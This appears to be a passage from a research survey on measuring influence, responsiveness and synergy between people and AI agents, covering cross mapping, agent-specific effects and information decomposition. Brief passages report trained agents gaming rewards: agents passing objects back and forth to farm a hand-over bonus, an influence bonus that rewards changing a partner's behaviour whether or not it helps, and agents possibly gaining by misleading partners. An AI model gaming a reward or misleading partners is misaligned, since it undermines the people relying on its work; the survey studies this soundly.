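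In a kitchen game, the common cause is often the state of the game. Suppose soup is ready half the time. When it is, the person picks up a dish with probability 0.9 and the agent clears the way to the serving area with probability 0.9. When it isn't, each does so with probability 0.1. Neither responds to the other, yet in 82% of recorded moments either both act or neither does. The mutual information between their actions is 0.32 bits, more than twice the value in the worked example, where the agent did respond to the person.

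In this case, the evaluator could solve the problem by analysing moments with and without soup separately. In a real game, few moments are exactly alike, and the common cause may be something nobody recorded, such as a sound from the next room.

An agent acting after a person does not prove that the person influenced it. Granger causality is a common test of whether the history of one series improves predictions of another. Yuan and Shou describe how it can fail if a hidden cause affects one variable after one time step and another after two. The earlier variable then helps to predict the later one without influencing it. Similarly, if a person reacts to an unrecorded signal slightly faster than the agent does, the agent will seem to be following the person.

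Convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology, assumes that a cause leaves traces in the history of whatever it affects. *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* (Cobey and Baskerville, 2016) explains and tests the method. To test whether a person influences an agent, an analyst would take the agent's last few positions, find earlier moments when its path looked similar, and estimate the person's current position as a weighted average of where the person was at those moments. If the estimates match the person's real positions and improve as the recording gets longer, the analyst concludes that the person influences the agent.

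Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied cross mapping to three predators chasing a faster prey. They compared three types of predator. Chasers headed for the prey. Spring predators also headed for it, but simulated springs tied their movements together. The third type was trained with a reinforcement learning method designed for teams.

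The learned predators had an average reward of 13.70, compared with 4.29 for the spring predators and 1.85 for the chasers. But cross mapping showed strong influence only among the spring predators. Influence was barely detectable among the learned predators and absent among the chasers.

Barton and colleagues made one predator swing about like a double pendulum instead of hunting, and measured whether the other predators' movements still depended on it. In ordinary play, all the predators react to the same prey, so their movements can be related even if they ignore each other. The intervention removed that common cause, but it also changed what they were testing, because a predator might sensibly ignore a teammate that has stopped hunting and still respond to one that hasn't. The result is good evidence that the learned predators didn't respond to arbitrary movements by a teammate, but weaker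 evidence that they didn't coordinate during a normal chase.

Without such an intervention, cross mapping often detects influence in a direction where there is none. Cobey and Baskerville found this when they applied it to simulated strains of a disease whose numbers rose and fell together. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to consider time lags, since a cause should come before its effect. Cobey and Baskerville got fewer false positives when they required the right time lag.

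Even then, the method often gave false positives when the system changed during the recording. With a constant transmission rate, it produced at most one false positive in 100 simulations. When the rate drifted slowly between two values at which the method had worked well, it produced 44. This is a particular problem for tests with people, who learn and change their strategy as they play.

Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026) got equally discouraging results in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, which simulated two viruses that follow the same seasons. When the viruses didn't interact, cross mapping correctly found no interaction only 33.1% of the time, Granger causality 31.0%, and transfer entropy, a measure of information flow, 33.3%. Outbreaks differ from cooking games, but in both, a shared rhythm can make independent series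 look connected. Recordings are useful for finding moments worth testing, but the evidence of influence should come from changing something.

### When influence is harmful or pointless

The influence measure does not distinguish a good response from a bad one. If we swap the top two rows of the worked example, the agent passes onions 90% of the time when the person has gone to get some and only 50% of the time when the person is waiting for them. This agent is less helpful, but its average influence is still 0.147 bits.

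Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can influence another without cooperating. In a small additional experiment, one agent was trapped in a box that another could open. Agents trained only on their own reward never opened it, while those with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of games. The bonus rewarded changing the other agent's behaviour, whether or not the change helped that agent, and opening the box was a good way to do this. If the other agent had started outside the box, the same bonus might have rewarded shutting it in.

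They argue that influence through messages is safer because the receiver can ignore a message and learns to act only on those that raise its reward. The receiver needs time to learn which messages to trust, and they note that agents in one-off encounters might gain from misleading each other. A person who has just met an agent has similarly had little time to learn which of its messages to trust.

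A person can also influence an agent in ways that don't help anyone. For example, if the agent shuffles left and right whenever the person turns round, each turn has a measurable influence on it.

An evaluator can deal with both problems by writing down, before the test, which response to each human action would serve the task, then reporting how much the probability of that response changes. This probability rises by 40 points in the worked example and falls by 40 if the rows are swapped. The test should also include changes the agent ought to ignore, such as which way the person faces while waiting. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* makes a similar distinction by scoring shifts in the expected direction separately from shifts the other way, which it calls "backfiring".

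### Influence that takes several steps

An agent's best response may come some time after the person's action. If someone sets out an onion while the agent is carrying a dish, the agent has to put the dish down before it can respond, so a measure that covers only its next action may miss the response.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that measures influence further into the future. It replaces one agent's action with each of 64 alternatives, keeping everything else the same, and uses a learned model to predict the next few steps in each case. From the second step on, all the agents follow their usual policies, so the effects of the change can build up. The influence score is the average difference between the teammates' predicted states, such as their positions or health, after the real action and after each alternative.

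The method then multiplies this score by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team's prospects have just improved. The gate is meant to avoid rewarding harmful influence, such as blocking a teammate who is about to catch the prey. But it depends on how the whole team is doing, so if one agent blocks a teammate while another makes a very good move, the gate can still be high for both.

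Yu and colleagues tested the method in simulated games without human participants. On six StarCraft maps, it won 86.0% of battles on average, compared with 78.1% for an earlier method that measures influence over one step and 73.3% for a standard method with no influence reward. On three of the maps, they also tried removing parts of the method:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 88.8% |
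| Three steps ahead, no gate | 84.4% |
| One step ahead, with gate | 82.5% |
| No influence reward | 75.6% |

Looking too far ahead lowered the win rate, to 74.7% with eight steps and 68.2% with ten. By then, the model's errors had grown so much that its predictions distinguished large effects from small ones no better than chance.

An evaluator who has the game's software doesn't need a learned model of the kitchen. They can measure human-to-agent influence over a single response without assuming anything about how the person would react. A longer rerun needs a model of the person, because the agent's new behaviour may lead the person to act differently too. Replaying the person's recorded actions would be misleading if those actions no longer made sense, for example if the person reached for a dish that the agent had already taken.

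The score also measures where teammates end up rather than how they choose to act. If a teammate's path is blocked, it ends up somewhere else even though it hasn't responded to anything. To measure responsiveness, the evaluator should compare the agent's choices as well as its position.

### An influence reward tested with people

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) also uses influence rewards to train agents for human teams. It introduces influence-based team steering, which trains Overcooked agents in three stages.

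The first stage creates a varied set of artificial teams and rewards agents for making useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. At each moment, the method identifies the action that should most change where the agents and objects in the kitchen are and who is holding what. It then predicts the probability that a teammate will take this action within the next few steps, with and without information about what the first agent just did. The reward is the increase in probability when that information is included. If setting down an onion raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward is 0.2, and if the probability falls, the reward is zero.

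In the second stage, a model learns to recognise which of these teams a game in progress most resembles. In the third, new agents practise with members of the teams and earn a bonus when the game becomes more like those of the high-scoring teams. A final agent then learns to imitate them.

Sheng and Paleja also tried rewarding hand-overs directly. Some agents learned to earn the bonus by passing objects back and forth. Biswas and colleagues' rule against loops is meant to prevent this.

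Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Everyone played in three kitchens with each of three agents: the new one, MEP, and GAMMA, which trains with partners from a generative model. The game waited for every player to act before moving on, so the agents could not gain an advantage by acting faster.

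The new agent's teams scored significantly higher in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In a kitchen where ingredients pass along a chain, people playing alone with an agent averaged 251.4 with the new one, 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, the averages were 479.1, 435.1 and 423.0. These results are encouraging, but they come from small groups, and people in the larger teams still trusted the agents less than they trusted their human teammates.

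The study measured the team's score, not influence between the people and the agent. Teams with the new agent may have scored higher because it responded better to people, was more skilful, or was easier for people to follow. The influence reward in the first stage also encourages an agent to affect its teammates, not to respond to them. The final agent receives a summary of recent play, so it could adapt to a person, but the study didn't test whether it does.

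Sheng and Paleja are releasing recordings of the 90 games with two people and one agent. A researcher with these recordings and a copy of the agent could return to moments when someone offered help, change what that person did, and see whether the agent acts differently.

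## Trace how much of the result passes through the other party

A team's score can stay the same even when the agent responds to a change in the person's behavior. Suppose a person and an agent each make three soups and earn 120 points between them. If the person stops cooking and the agent speeds up to make all six, the team still earns 120. The person's change lowered the score by 60 points, and the agent's response raised it by 60. A measure of influence on the agent's actions would detect the response but not how many points it added, and the score alone would show no change.

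Conversely, a person's action can raise the score a great deal without changing what the agent does. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to separate an action's direct effect on the result from its effect through the partner's response. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to do this and tries it on a simulated hospital patient.

### Two routes from an action to the result

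Their example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step an AI proposes a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another. Suppose the AI proposes treatment C and the patient dies, but would probably have lived if the AI had proposed treatment E. The difference between those outcomes is the total effect of changing the proposal. It may be large because E is a better treatment than C. But it would be just as large if E were no better and the patient would have lived only because the clinician would have overridden E with something that worked.

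To separate the two routes, Triantafyllou and colleagues use a structural causal model, which writes every variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and a random "noise" term. The noise stands for everything that nobody recorded. Here S is the patient's state, A is the two parties' actions together, Aᵢ is the action of party i, and each U is a noise term:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Sₜ, Uᵢ,ₜ)

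Once the noise has definite values, the whole history follows from these equations. To ask what would have happened to this particular patient, the analyst works out which noise values could have produced the record, keeps them, changes one action and runs the equations again. The patient then has the same luck as before. For an outcome y, such as survival, the total counterfactual effect of changing the action to a is

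total effect = P(y if the action had been a, given the record) − P(y, given the record)

The last term is always 0 or 1, because the record shows what happened.

### The agent-specific effect

The part of the effect that passes through the clinician comes from comparing three runs of the same case.

| Run | AI's proposal at the moment in question | Clinician's later actions | AI's later proposals |
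|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | C | As they happened | As they happened |
| Changed | E | Whatever the clinician would then do | Whatever the AI would then propose |
| Mixed | C | Copied from the changed run | Copied from the recorded run |

In every run, the patient's condition follows from the actions and the same noise. The clinician-specific effect is

P(y in the mixed run) − P(y in the recorded run)

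The AI does exactly the same thing in these two runs, so any difference in the outcome must come from what the clinician would have done differently.

An older tool, the path-specific effect, compares only two runs. It switches off some of the arrows in a causal diagram and measures the effect along the rest. To isolate the clinician, an analyst could let the clinician see proposal E, while the patient's condition develops as if the AI had proposed C and the AI's later proposals stay as recorded. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how this can fail. A clinician might ignore proposals but take over whenever the patient becomes critical. Proposal E could then affect whether the clinician takes over by changing whether the patient becomes critical. But the analyst has cut the link between E and the patient's condition, so the measured effect is always zero.

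If the analyst restores that link, the clinician can react again, but the measure can then be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything, because E itself may help the patient. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors. The clinician reacts to E in the changed run, and the analyst then measures how those reactions affect the patient in the mixed run, where the AI still proposes C.

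A drawback of this solution is that the mixed run could never happen, because in it the clinician gives treatments chosen for a patient in a different condition. The result can therefore be used to account for an effect, but not to predict what a clinician would do.

### Why the data do not settle the answer

Suppose treatment C saves 50 of every 100 patients and treatment E saves 80, and a patient has died on C. If E saves everyone C would have saved, it also saves 30 of the 50 who die on C, so this patient would have had a 60% chance of surviving on E. But if E fails only with people C would have saved, it saves all 50 who die on C, and the chance would have been 100%. Even a perfect randomised trial couldn't show which is true, because no patient gets both treatments. Statisticians call a chance like this non-identifiable.

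Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that there is a single answer if the noise terms are independent of one another and satisfy one additional assumption, noise monotonicity. The analyst ranks each variable's possible values and assumes that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked one, whatever the circumstances. In the example, the noise could be a patient's robustness on a scale from 0 to 100. Patients below 50 die on C, and patients below 20 die on E. Someone who died on C is therefore between 0 and 50, and E would save those from 20 to 50, which is 60% of that range.

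Records of what happened can't refute this assumption, because Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that a model satisfying it can reproduce any decision process of this kind. The assumption therefore has to be justified on other grounds, which is easier for death and survival, since they have a natural order, than for eight different treatments.

With the assumption in place, the calculation is simple:

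1. Draw a set of noise values that could have produced the record.
2. Run the case with the changed action, let everyone respond, and save the actions of the party under study.
3. Run it again with the original action. The party under study repeats its saved actions and everyone else repeats the recorded ones.
4. Note whether the outcome occurred.
5. Repeat many times (100 in the experiments), and subtract the recorded outcome from the average.

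### Tests with a known model and a simulated patient

The first experiment was a game in which six agents cross a small network and succeed if two of them finish at each of three end points. The agents moved at random between 5% and 30% of the time. Because the researchers had built the game, they knew the true causal model and could check their estimates against it. In 500 failed games, they found 854 changes to a single action that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 75 percentage points.

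Errors of up to 5 points in the estimates of the agents' random-move rates did little harm. Assuming the wrong order of moves (up, down, straight) could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the right order did not. This exception is expected mathematically, because a reversed order still matches high values with high and low with low.

In the sepsis experiment, the simulated patient had four vital signs and sometimes diabetes. The eight treatments were combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The team succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or went home earlier. To give the clinician something to override, the researchers trained the AI on a version of the simulator in which antibiotics worked too well and vasopressors not well enough. The clinician was also a program, and a trust setting that was the same for every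 patient state determined how often it accepted the AI's proposals.

They simulated 100 failed treatments at each level of trust and kept the 9,197 changes of action with a total effect of at least 0.8. The clinician's response often mattered a great deal. Even with trust at 0.6, close to 40% of the changes to the AI's proposals had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. This effect shrank as trust rose and reached zero at full trust, while the path-specific measure stayed positive. Five other randomly chosen orderings gave similar patterns, which is reassuring because the right ordering for this simulator is unknown.

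Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. The experiment only weakly supports this, because it recovered a number the researchers had set themselves, and counting overrides would have been an easier way to recover it.

The zero at full trust also depends on their choice to record accepting a proposal as doing nothing. If they had instead recorded which treatment the clinician gave, a fully trusting clinician would give E in the changed run and therefore also in the mixed run, and the whole effect would pass through the clinician. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether approving a proposal counts as an action, because that choice can move the measure from zero to the whole effect.

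Real doctors are more likely to override AI advice when it is unsafe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin and invented AI advice. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations but only 29% of the safe ones. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians, who often followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others.

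Poor advice can also help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US physicians imperfect recommendations in six difficult cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although following every recommendation would have led to it only 31.8% of the time. The researchers think that weak advice prompted the physicians to reconsider. The definition of an agent-specific effect allows for all of this because it lets the clinician respond to a proposal in any way. But an estimate of the effect will be wrong if it relies on a simulated clinician with a single trust setting.

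### From the person's action, through the agent, to the result

To test whether an agent uses a person's input, the evaluator reverses the roles, changing the person's action and copying the agent's responses to that change into the mixed run.

In a hypothetical kitchen game, the person decides whether to cook. The agent sees that decision, then chooses its own job for the rest of the game. In the recorded game, the person stood idle and the agent cooked alone for 60 points. The table gives the score for every combination of their choices.

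| | Agent cooks alone | Agent only fetches dishes and serves |
|---|---|---|
| Person stands idle | 60 | 0 |
| Person cooks | 120 | 140 |

Suppose an agent always cooks alone, and the team scores 60 in the recorded run. If the person had cooked, the team would have scored 120, so the total effect of the person's choice is 60 points. But the agent would have acted the same way, so the mixed run is the same as the recorded one and also scores 60. The part of the effect that passes through the agent is therefore 60 − 60 = 0.

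An agent might instead switch to fetching dishes when the person cooks. The team would then have scored 140, a total effect of 80. In the mixed run, the person stands idle while the agent fetches dishes, so nobody makes soup. The team scores 0, and the agent-specific effect is 0 − 60 = −60. By this measure, the agent that works with the person looks worse than the one that ignores them.

The negative number is correct under the definition, which measures what the agent's response would achieve without the person's change. An evaluator studying collaboration usually wants to know what the response adds given that change. To measure this, they can let the person cook while holding the agent to its recorded actions, which gives 120 points. Letting the agent switch jobs raises the score to 140, so its response adds 20 points, compared with 0 for the agent that always cooks alone. A report should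 include both this added value and the agent-specific effect, because an agent-specific effect of zero or less doesn't prove that the agent ignored the person.

### Dividing an effect among several parties

The same research group went on to break down the total effect completely. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use a mixed run in which every party's later actions come from the changed run, and add up the two steps:

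total effect = (mixed − recorded) + (changed − mixed)

They attribute the first bracket to the parties' behaviour and the second to the environment. For the kitchen agent that switches jobs, this gives 80 = −60 + 140. The sum is right, but attributing all 140 points to the environment overstates its role, since the team earns them only if the agent fetches the dishes.

In their main example, a clinician accepts an AI's proposal to ventilate a patient at step 10, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, treatment would have had about a 0.82 probability of success. Of that 0.82, 0.374 comes from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards and 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition.

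Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 0.374 between the two parties using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party's share is the average of what its response adds when only that party responds and what it adds when the other responds too. A rule like this is necessary because the parties' separate effects rarely sum to their joint effect. Across 8,728 changes of action, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%.

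By this calculation, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the failed treatment. The remaining 26.5%, or about 0.22 of the 0.82, is the part of the clinician's effect that would have passed through the AI's later proposals. This is an estimate for one simulated patient, but an evaluator would want the same kind of figure for a person and an agent.

The analysis can miss the response of an AI assistant that acts only through others. In another experiment, a language model told two simulated actors which coloured objects to pick up and where to deliver them. When the researchers forced one actor to take a green object instead of a pink one, the language model responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point. Yet the language model's share of the effect was zero, the same as that of the other actor, which hadn't responded at all. Because the language model could affect the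 outcome only through the actors, the effect of its new instruction was credited to the actor that carried it out.

An assistant that only gives advice always has an agent-specific effect of zero for the same reason. In the mixed run, the person repeats their recorded actions whatever the assistant now tells them. To find out whether the advice mattered, an evaluator has to keep the advice as recorded and let the person respond to it.

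### When the assumptions fail

If the partner is a program in a simulator, the evaluator can save the random numbers and repeat all three runs exactly. With a person, the noise is unknown, and the evaluator must model what they would have done next in the changed run. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. A tired clinician may make several poor decisions in a row, and a remark from a nurse may affect both the clinician's choice and what they type into the system. The method also assumes that each party follows a fixed policy, but people learn about an agent as they work with it.

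One way to rely less on assumptions is to report a range. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the lowest and highest probabilities allowed by any causal model consistent with the data. In a small example, an event with an ordinary probability of 0.6 could have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. A popular causal model gave the single value 0.65, although the data allowed any value in that range. Adding two assumptions about how outcomes carry over from the record narrowed the range to exactly 0.6. Their later paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), widens the ranges to allow for transition probabilities estimated from limited data.

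In a long case, the changed run can drift so far from the record that the record no longer provides any information about it, as Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. If the imagined patient reaches a condition whose possible next states don't overlap with those in the record, the calculation only predicts what would happen to a typical patient. It therefore makes sense to change actions close to the result, or to check how soon the record stops being informative about the changed run.

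*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to save the random state of the process that picks each word and reuse it with a different prompt. This makes the changed run possible, but it can preserve the word the agent chose rather than what the word meant. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the scene is changed to one with a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal, reusing the random state makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, even though its original choice was the cautious one.

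Their solution is to label actions by meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carry over the label instead of the words. An evaluator could also label an assistant's replies as asking for information, accepting a correction or carrying on regardless. The labels need to be defined before the test because the result depends on them.

The evaluator also has to regenerate the rest of the conversation after the change because, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, changing an action alters the history that later decisions depend on.

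## Separate joint contribution from what each party supplies alone

Calculating an agent-specific effect means tracing one changed action through one game, which requires a causal model. With records of many games, an evaluator can instead measure how well each party's contribution predicts the outcome, alone and together with the other's. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, does this by dividing the information the two contributions give about the outcome into four parts.

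Let H be what the person did, A what the agent did and Y the outcome. In the form that Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply to human-AI teams, the equation is

I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y) + Syn(H, A; Y)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the outcome and the two contributions taken together. Un(H) is the unique information that only the person's contribution provides, and Un(A) is the unique information that only the agent's provides. Red is redundant information, which either contribution provides by itself. Syn is synergy, the information available only from both contributions together.

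Suppose the person and the agent each make a yes-or-no choice, with both answers equally likely. The outcome is also yes or no.

| How the outcome arises | Unique to person | Unique to agent | Redundant | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies the agent's choice, which is unrelated to the person's | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Both always make the same choice, and it copies that | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
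| It is yes if exactly one of them chose yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

An agent that bypasses the person should produce the pattern in the first row, where the person's choice doesn't help predict the result. The same pattern would appear if the person had nothing useful to offer. In the second row, either party's choice predicts the outcome perfectly, so we can't tell from the data whether the agent followed the person, the person followed the agent, or both followed something else. The third row is the "exclusive or" of logic. Someone who knows only one choice can only guess the outcome, but the two choices together determine it.

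### Three equations for four unknowns

An evaluator can calculate three quantities from the records:

- I(H; Y) = Un(H) + Red
- I(A; Y) = Un(A) + Red
- I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red + Syn

These are three equations with four unknowns. In the one-bit cases the answer is still clear as long as no part can be negative. With the exclusive or, for instance, neither choice alone carries any information, so the unique and redundant parts must all be zero. Most data don't settle the matter so neatly, and the evaluator has to add a rule for one of the parts, usually redundancy. Rearranging the equations shows what depends on that rule:

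Syn = I(H, A; Y) − I(H; Y) − I(A; Y) + Red

In the formula, each extra bit of redundancy raises synergy by one bit. A common rule, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy to the smaller of I(H; Y) and I(A; Y). Riedl and Rosas note that this is an upper limit on redundancy, so the rule also gives the highest possible synergy.

If a soup is served only when both cooks do their part, and each does so half the time, independently of the other, their two choices together carry 0.811 bits of information about whether the soup is served. Each choice alone carries 0.311 bits. The minimum rule puts the synergy at 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas get 0.311 bits for the same case with another method, which measures the most a signal could reveal about the outcome while revealing nothing about either cook's own choice.

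The choice of rule matters even more when the cooks work separately. Suppose two cooks each have an even chance of finishing a soup, and the evaluator records which of them succeeded. The record contains 2 bits, one about each cook. The minimum rule still gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though neither cook affected the other. The BROJA rule, named for its authors' initials, gives the sensible answer of 1 bit unique to each cook and no synergy.

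BROJA doesn't correct for a poorly chosen outcome, though. If the evaluator records only the team's total (none, one or two soups), both rules count 1 of the 1.5 bits as synergy. One cook's result leaves the total uncertain until the other's is known, and the decomposition counts the information that resolves this uncertainty as synergy. Solo work can therefore look like joint work. It is better to record a more specific outcome, such as which soups were finished and by whom.

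Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting a second redundancy measure that could disagree with the first, and running the software on cases with known answers, including the exclusive or and the two independent cooks.

### Synergy can fall as an agent becomes more responsive

Synergy doesn't measure responsiveness, even with a good outcome variable and a good rule. In a hypothetical kitchen with two jobs, a person and an agent make a soup only if they take different jobs. The person picks a job by coin toss, and the agent can see that choice before picking its own.

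| Agent's policy | Soups made | Synergy | Mutual information between the two choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick by coin toss | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Take the other job 90% of the time, half-heartedly copying otherwise | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always take the other job | 100% | 0 | 1 bit |

In this kitchen, synergy and the agent's responsiveness always add up to 1 bit, so synergy is highest when the agent ignores the person. A perfectly responsive agent has no synergy because its team always succeeds, which leaves no variation in the outcome for the decomposition to explain.

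The coin-tossing agent's score measures structural interdependence, because the result depends on the combination of the two jobs. An evaluator can measure this property by randomising both parties' actions and calculating the synergy. Responsiveness needs a separate test. Riedl and Rosas warn in their guidelines against drawing causal conclusions from synergy in observational data.

### Synergy between artificial players

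In *Quantifying Cooperation Between Artificial Agents Using Information Theory*, Wollstadt and Krüger (2022) of the Honda Research Institute Europe propose synergy as a direct measure of cooperation. They define cooperation as coordinated work on interdependent subtasks that makes each agent's actions easier, and they reason that such help should appear as synergy between the agents' actions.

They tested this in a grid world where two agents collect food. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's. They varied the share of items that needed both agents from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. Some agents moved at random, some always went for the nearest food whether or not they could collect it, and some chose food that was close to both agents and that they could collect together. The last type, which cooperated,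 had significantly higher synergy than the other two, and the difference was larger when more of the food needed both agents.

In *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory*, Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth (2023) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can give a hint, discard a card or play one. The researchers simulated 1,000 games in each setting with five agents that followed fixed rules. They measured the synergy between one agent's action, the next agent's action and the result of that second action, which was an error, no point or a point.

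Synergy correlated closely with average score, at 0.90 when agents played with copies of themselves and 0.99 when the best agent played with the others. Each correlation rests on about five pairings. Wollstadt and colleagues accept that a measure that tracks the score so closely adds little in Hanabi, but they expect it to be more useful where a high score doesn't require cooperation. Evaluators most need a separate measure in those settings, which the Hanabi experiments didn't test.

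Their comparison of a stronger and a weaker agent is more useful. Synergy was higher for points that followed the weaker agent's actions than for those that followed the stronger agent's, which they interpret as one-sided help for the weaker player. Neither study included people, but an evaluator could calculate the same two figures for a person and an agent. If synergy were high after the person's turns and low after the agent's, the agent might be giving useful hints but making little use of the person's. Rerunning the task with a different hint could test this.

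Positive synergy doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents propose numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten correct in the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other. Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment. When each agent was given a different persona and told to think about what the others might do, the agents behaved in complementary ways directed at the target. According to Riedl and Rosas, synergy and redundancy predicted success in this experiment only in combination.

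One of the experiment's robustness checks is weaker than Riedl suggests. It repeats the analysis with the minimum rule, which Riedl describes as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But by the formula above, overestimating redundancy raises the estimate of synergy.

### Small samples create synergy

Small samples inflate synergy even more than they inflate estimates of influence, because synergy depends on the many possible combinations of two parties' actions and the outcome. If the person has a possible actions, the agent has b and there are c outcomes, a standard approximation for the false synergy in N independent turns of completely unrelated data is

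(a − 1)(b − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

This excludes any error in the redundancy. With three kinds of action each and three outcomes, as in the Hanabi study, an estimate from 100 turns would show about 0.06 bits of synergy even if there were none. With 20 kinds of action each, it would take about 9,000 turns to reduce the error to that size. The number of parts also grows extremely fast with the number of parties, and Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation infeasible for six or more.

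The usual remedy is to sort actions into a few broad categories. Riedl reduced each guess to one of two values and added half a count to every possible combination, so that combinations missing from the data didn't count as impossible. But broad categories can hide the differences that matter, such as whether a hint in Hanabi was about the right card or the wrong one.

Shuffling helps show how much of an estimate is spurious. Riedl used two kinds of shuffle to separate stable roles from moment-to-moment coordination. One mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other shifted each agent's guesses in time. For a person and an agent, the simplest version is to shuffle the outcomes across turns and recalculate the synergy many times. This removes any real connection with the outcome, so the average result indicates how much synergy the sample size alone would produce.

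### A study of people answering questions with chatbots

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied real people using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates how able each person is and how difficult each question is, which allows a fair comparison between people who answered different questions. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

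so a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

The study had 667 participants. They answered some questions from an AI benchmark alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got about 56% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*

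Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points over working alone, and Llama raised it by 23, after adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability. Llama helped this much even though it was less accurate than the people using it. People of lower ability gained the most, but those of higher ability still did best overall.

These gains are over the person alone, so they don't establish complementarity, which requires the pair to beat the AI alone as well. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used the same two models and subject areas with a similar design, and found that people using GPT-4o for mathematics did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The studies are so similar that anyone combining their results should first check whether they share participants.

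Riedl and Weidmann also estimated two abilities for each person, one for answering questions alone and one for answering them with AI, and found them to be distinct. As evidence, Riedl and Rosas report a difference of 50.9 (standard error 10.2) in expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts new answers. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

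Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, predicted how well participants did with AI but not how well they did alone. Some participants asked the chatbot for help with "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others explained that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. Riedl and Weidmann measured theory of mind but didn't manipulate it, so something related to it, such as writing clearly, could account for part of the effect.

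### Gains on questions the AI could not answer

In Riedl and Rosas's study, the most interesting result for a test of joint contribution is that people did better with the AI than without it even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. The gain was 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). If this figure is in log-odds, the usual unit for such models, it would raise a 30% chance of a correct answer to about 49%. People who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more on those the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80). Simple copying wouldn't produce this pattern, because copying wrong answers doesn't help.

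Riedl and Rosas use these results to argue that the pairs produced synergy in the information-theoretic sense, by ruling out the other three parts:

1. The gain isn't unique to the person, because ability with AI differs from ability alone.
2. It isn't unique to the AI, because the AI alone can't answer these questions.
3. It isn't redundant, at least on questions that are also hard for people, because neither party has the answer to share.

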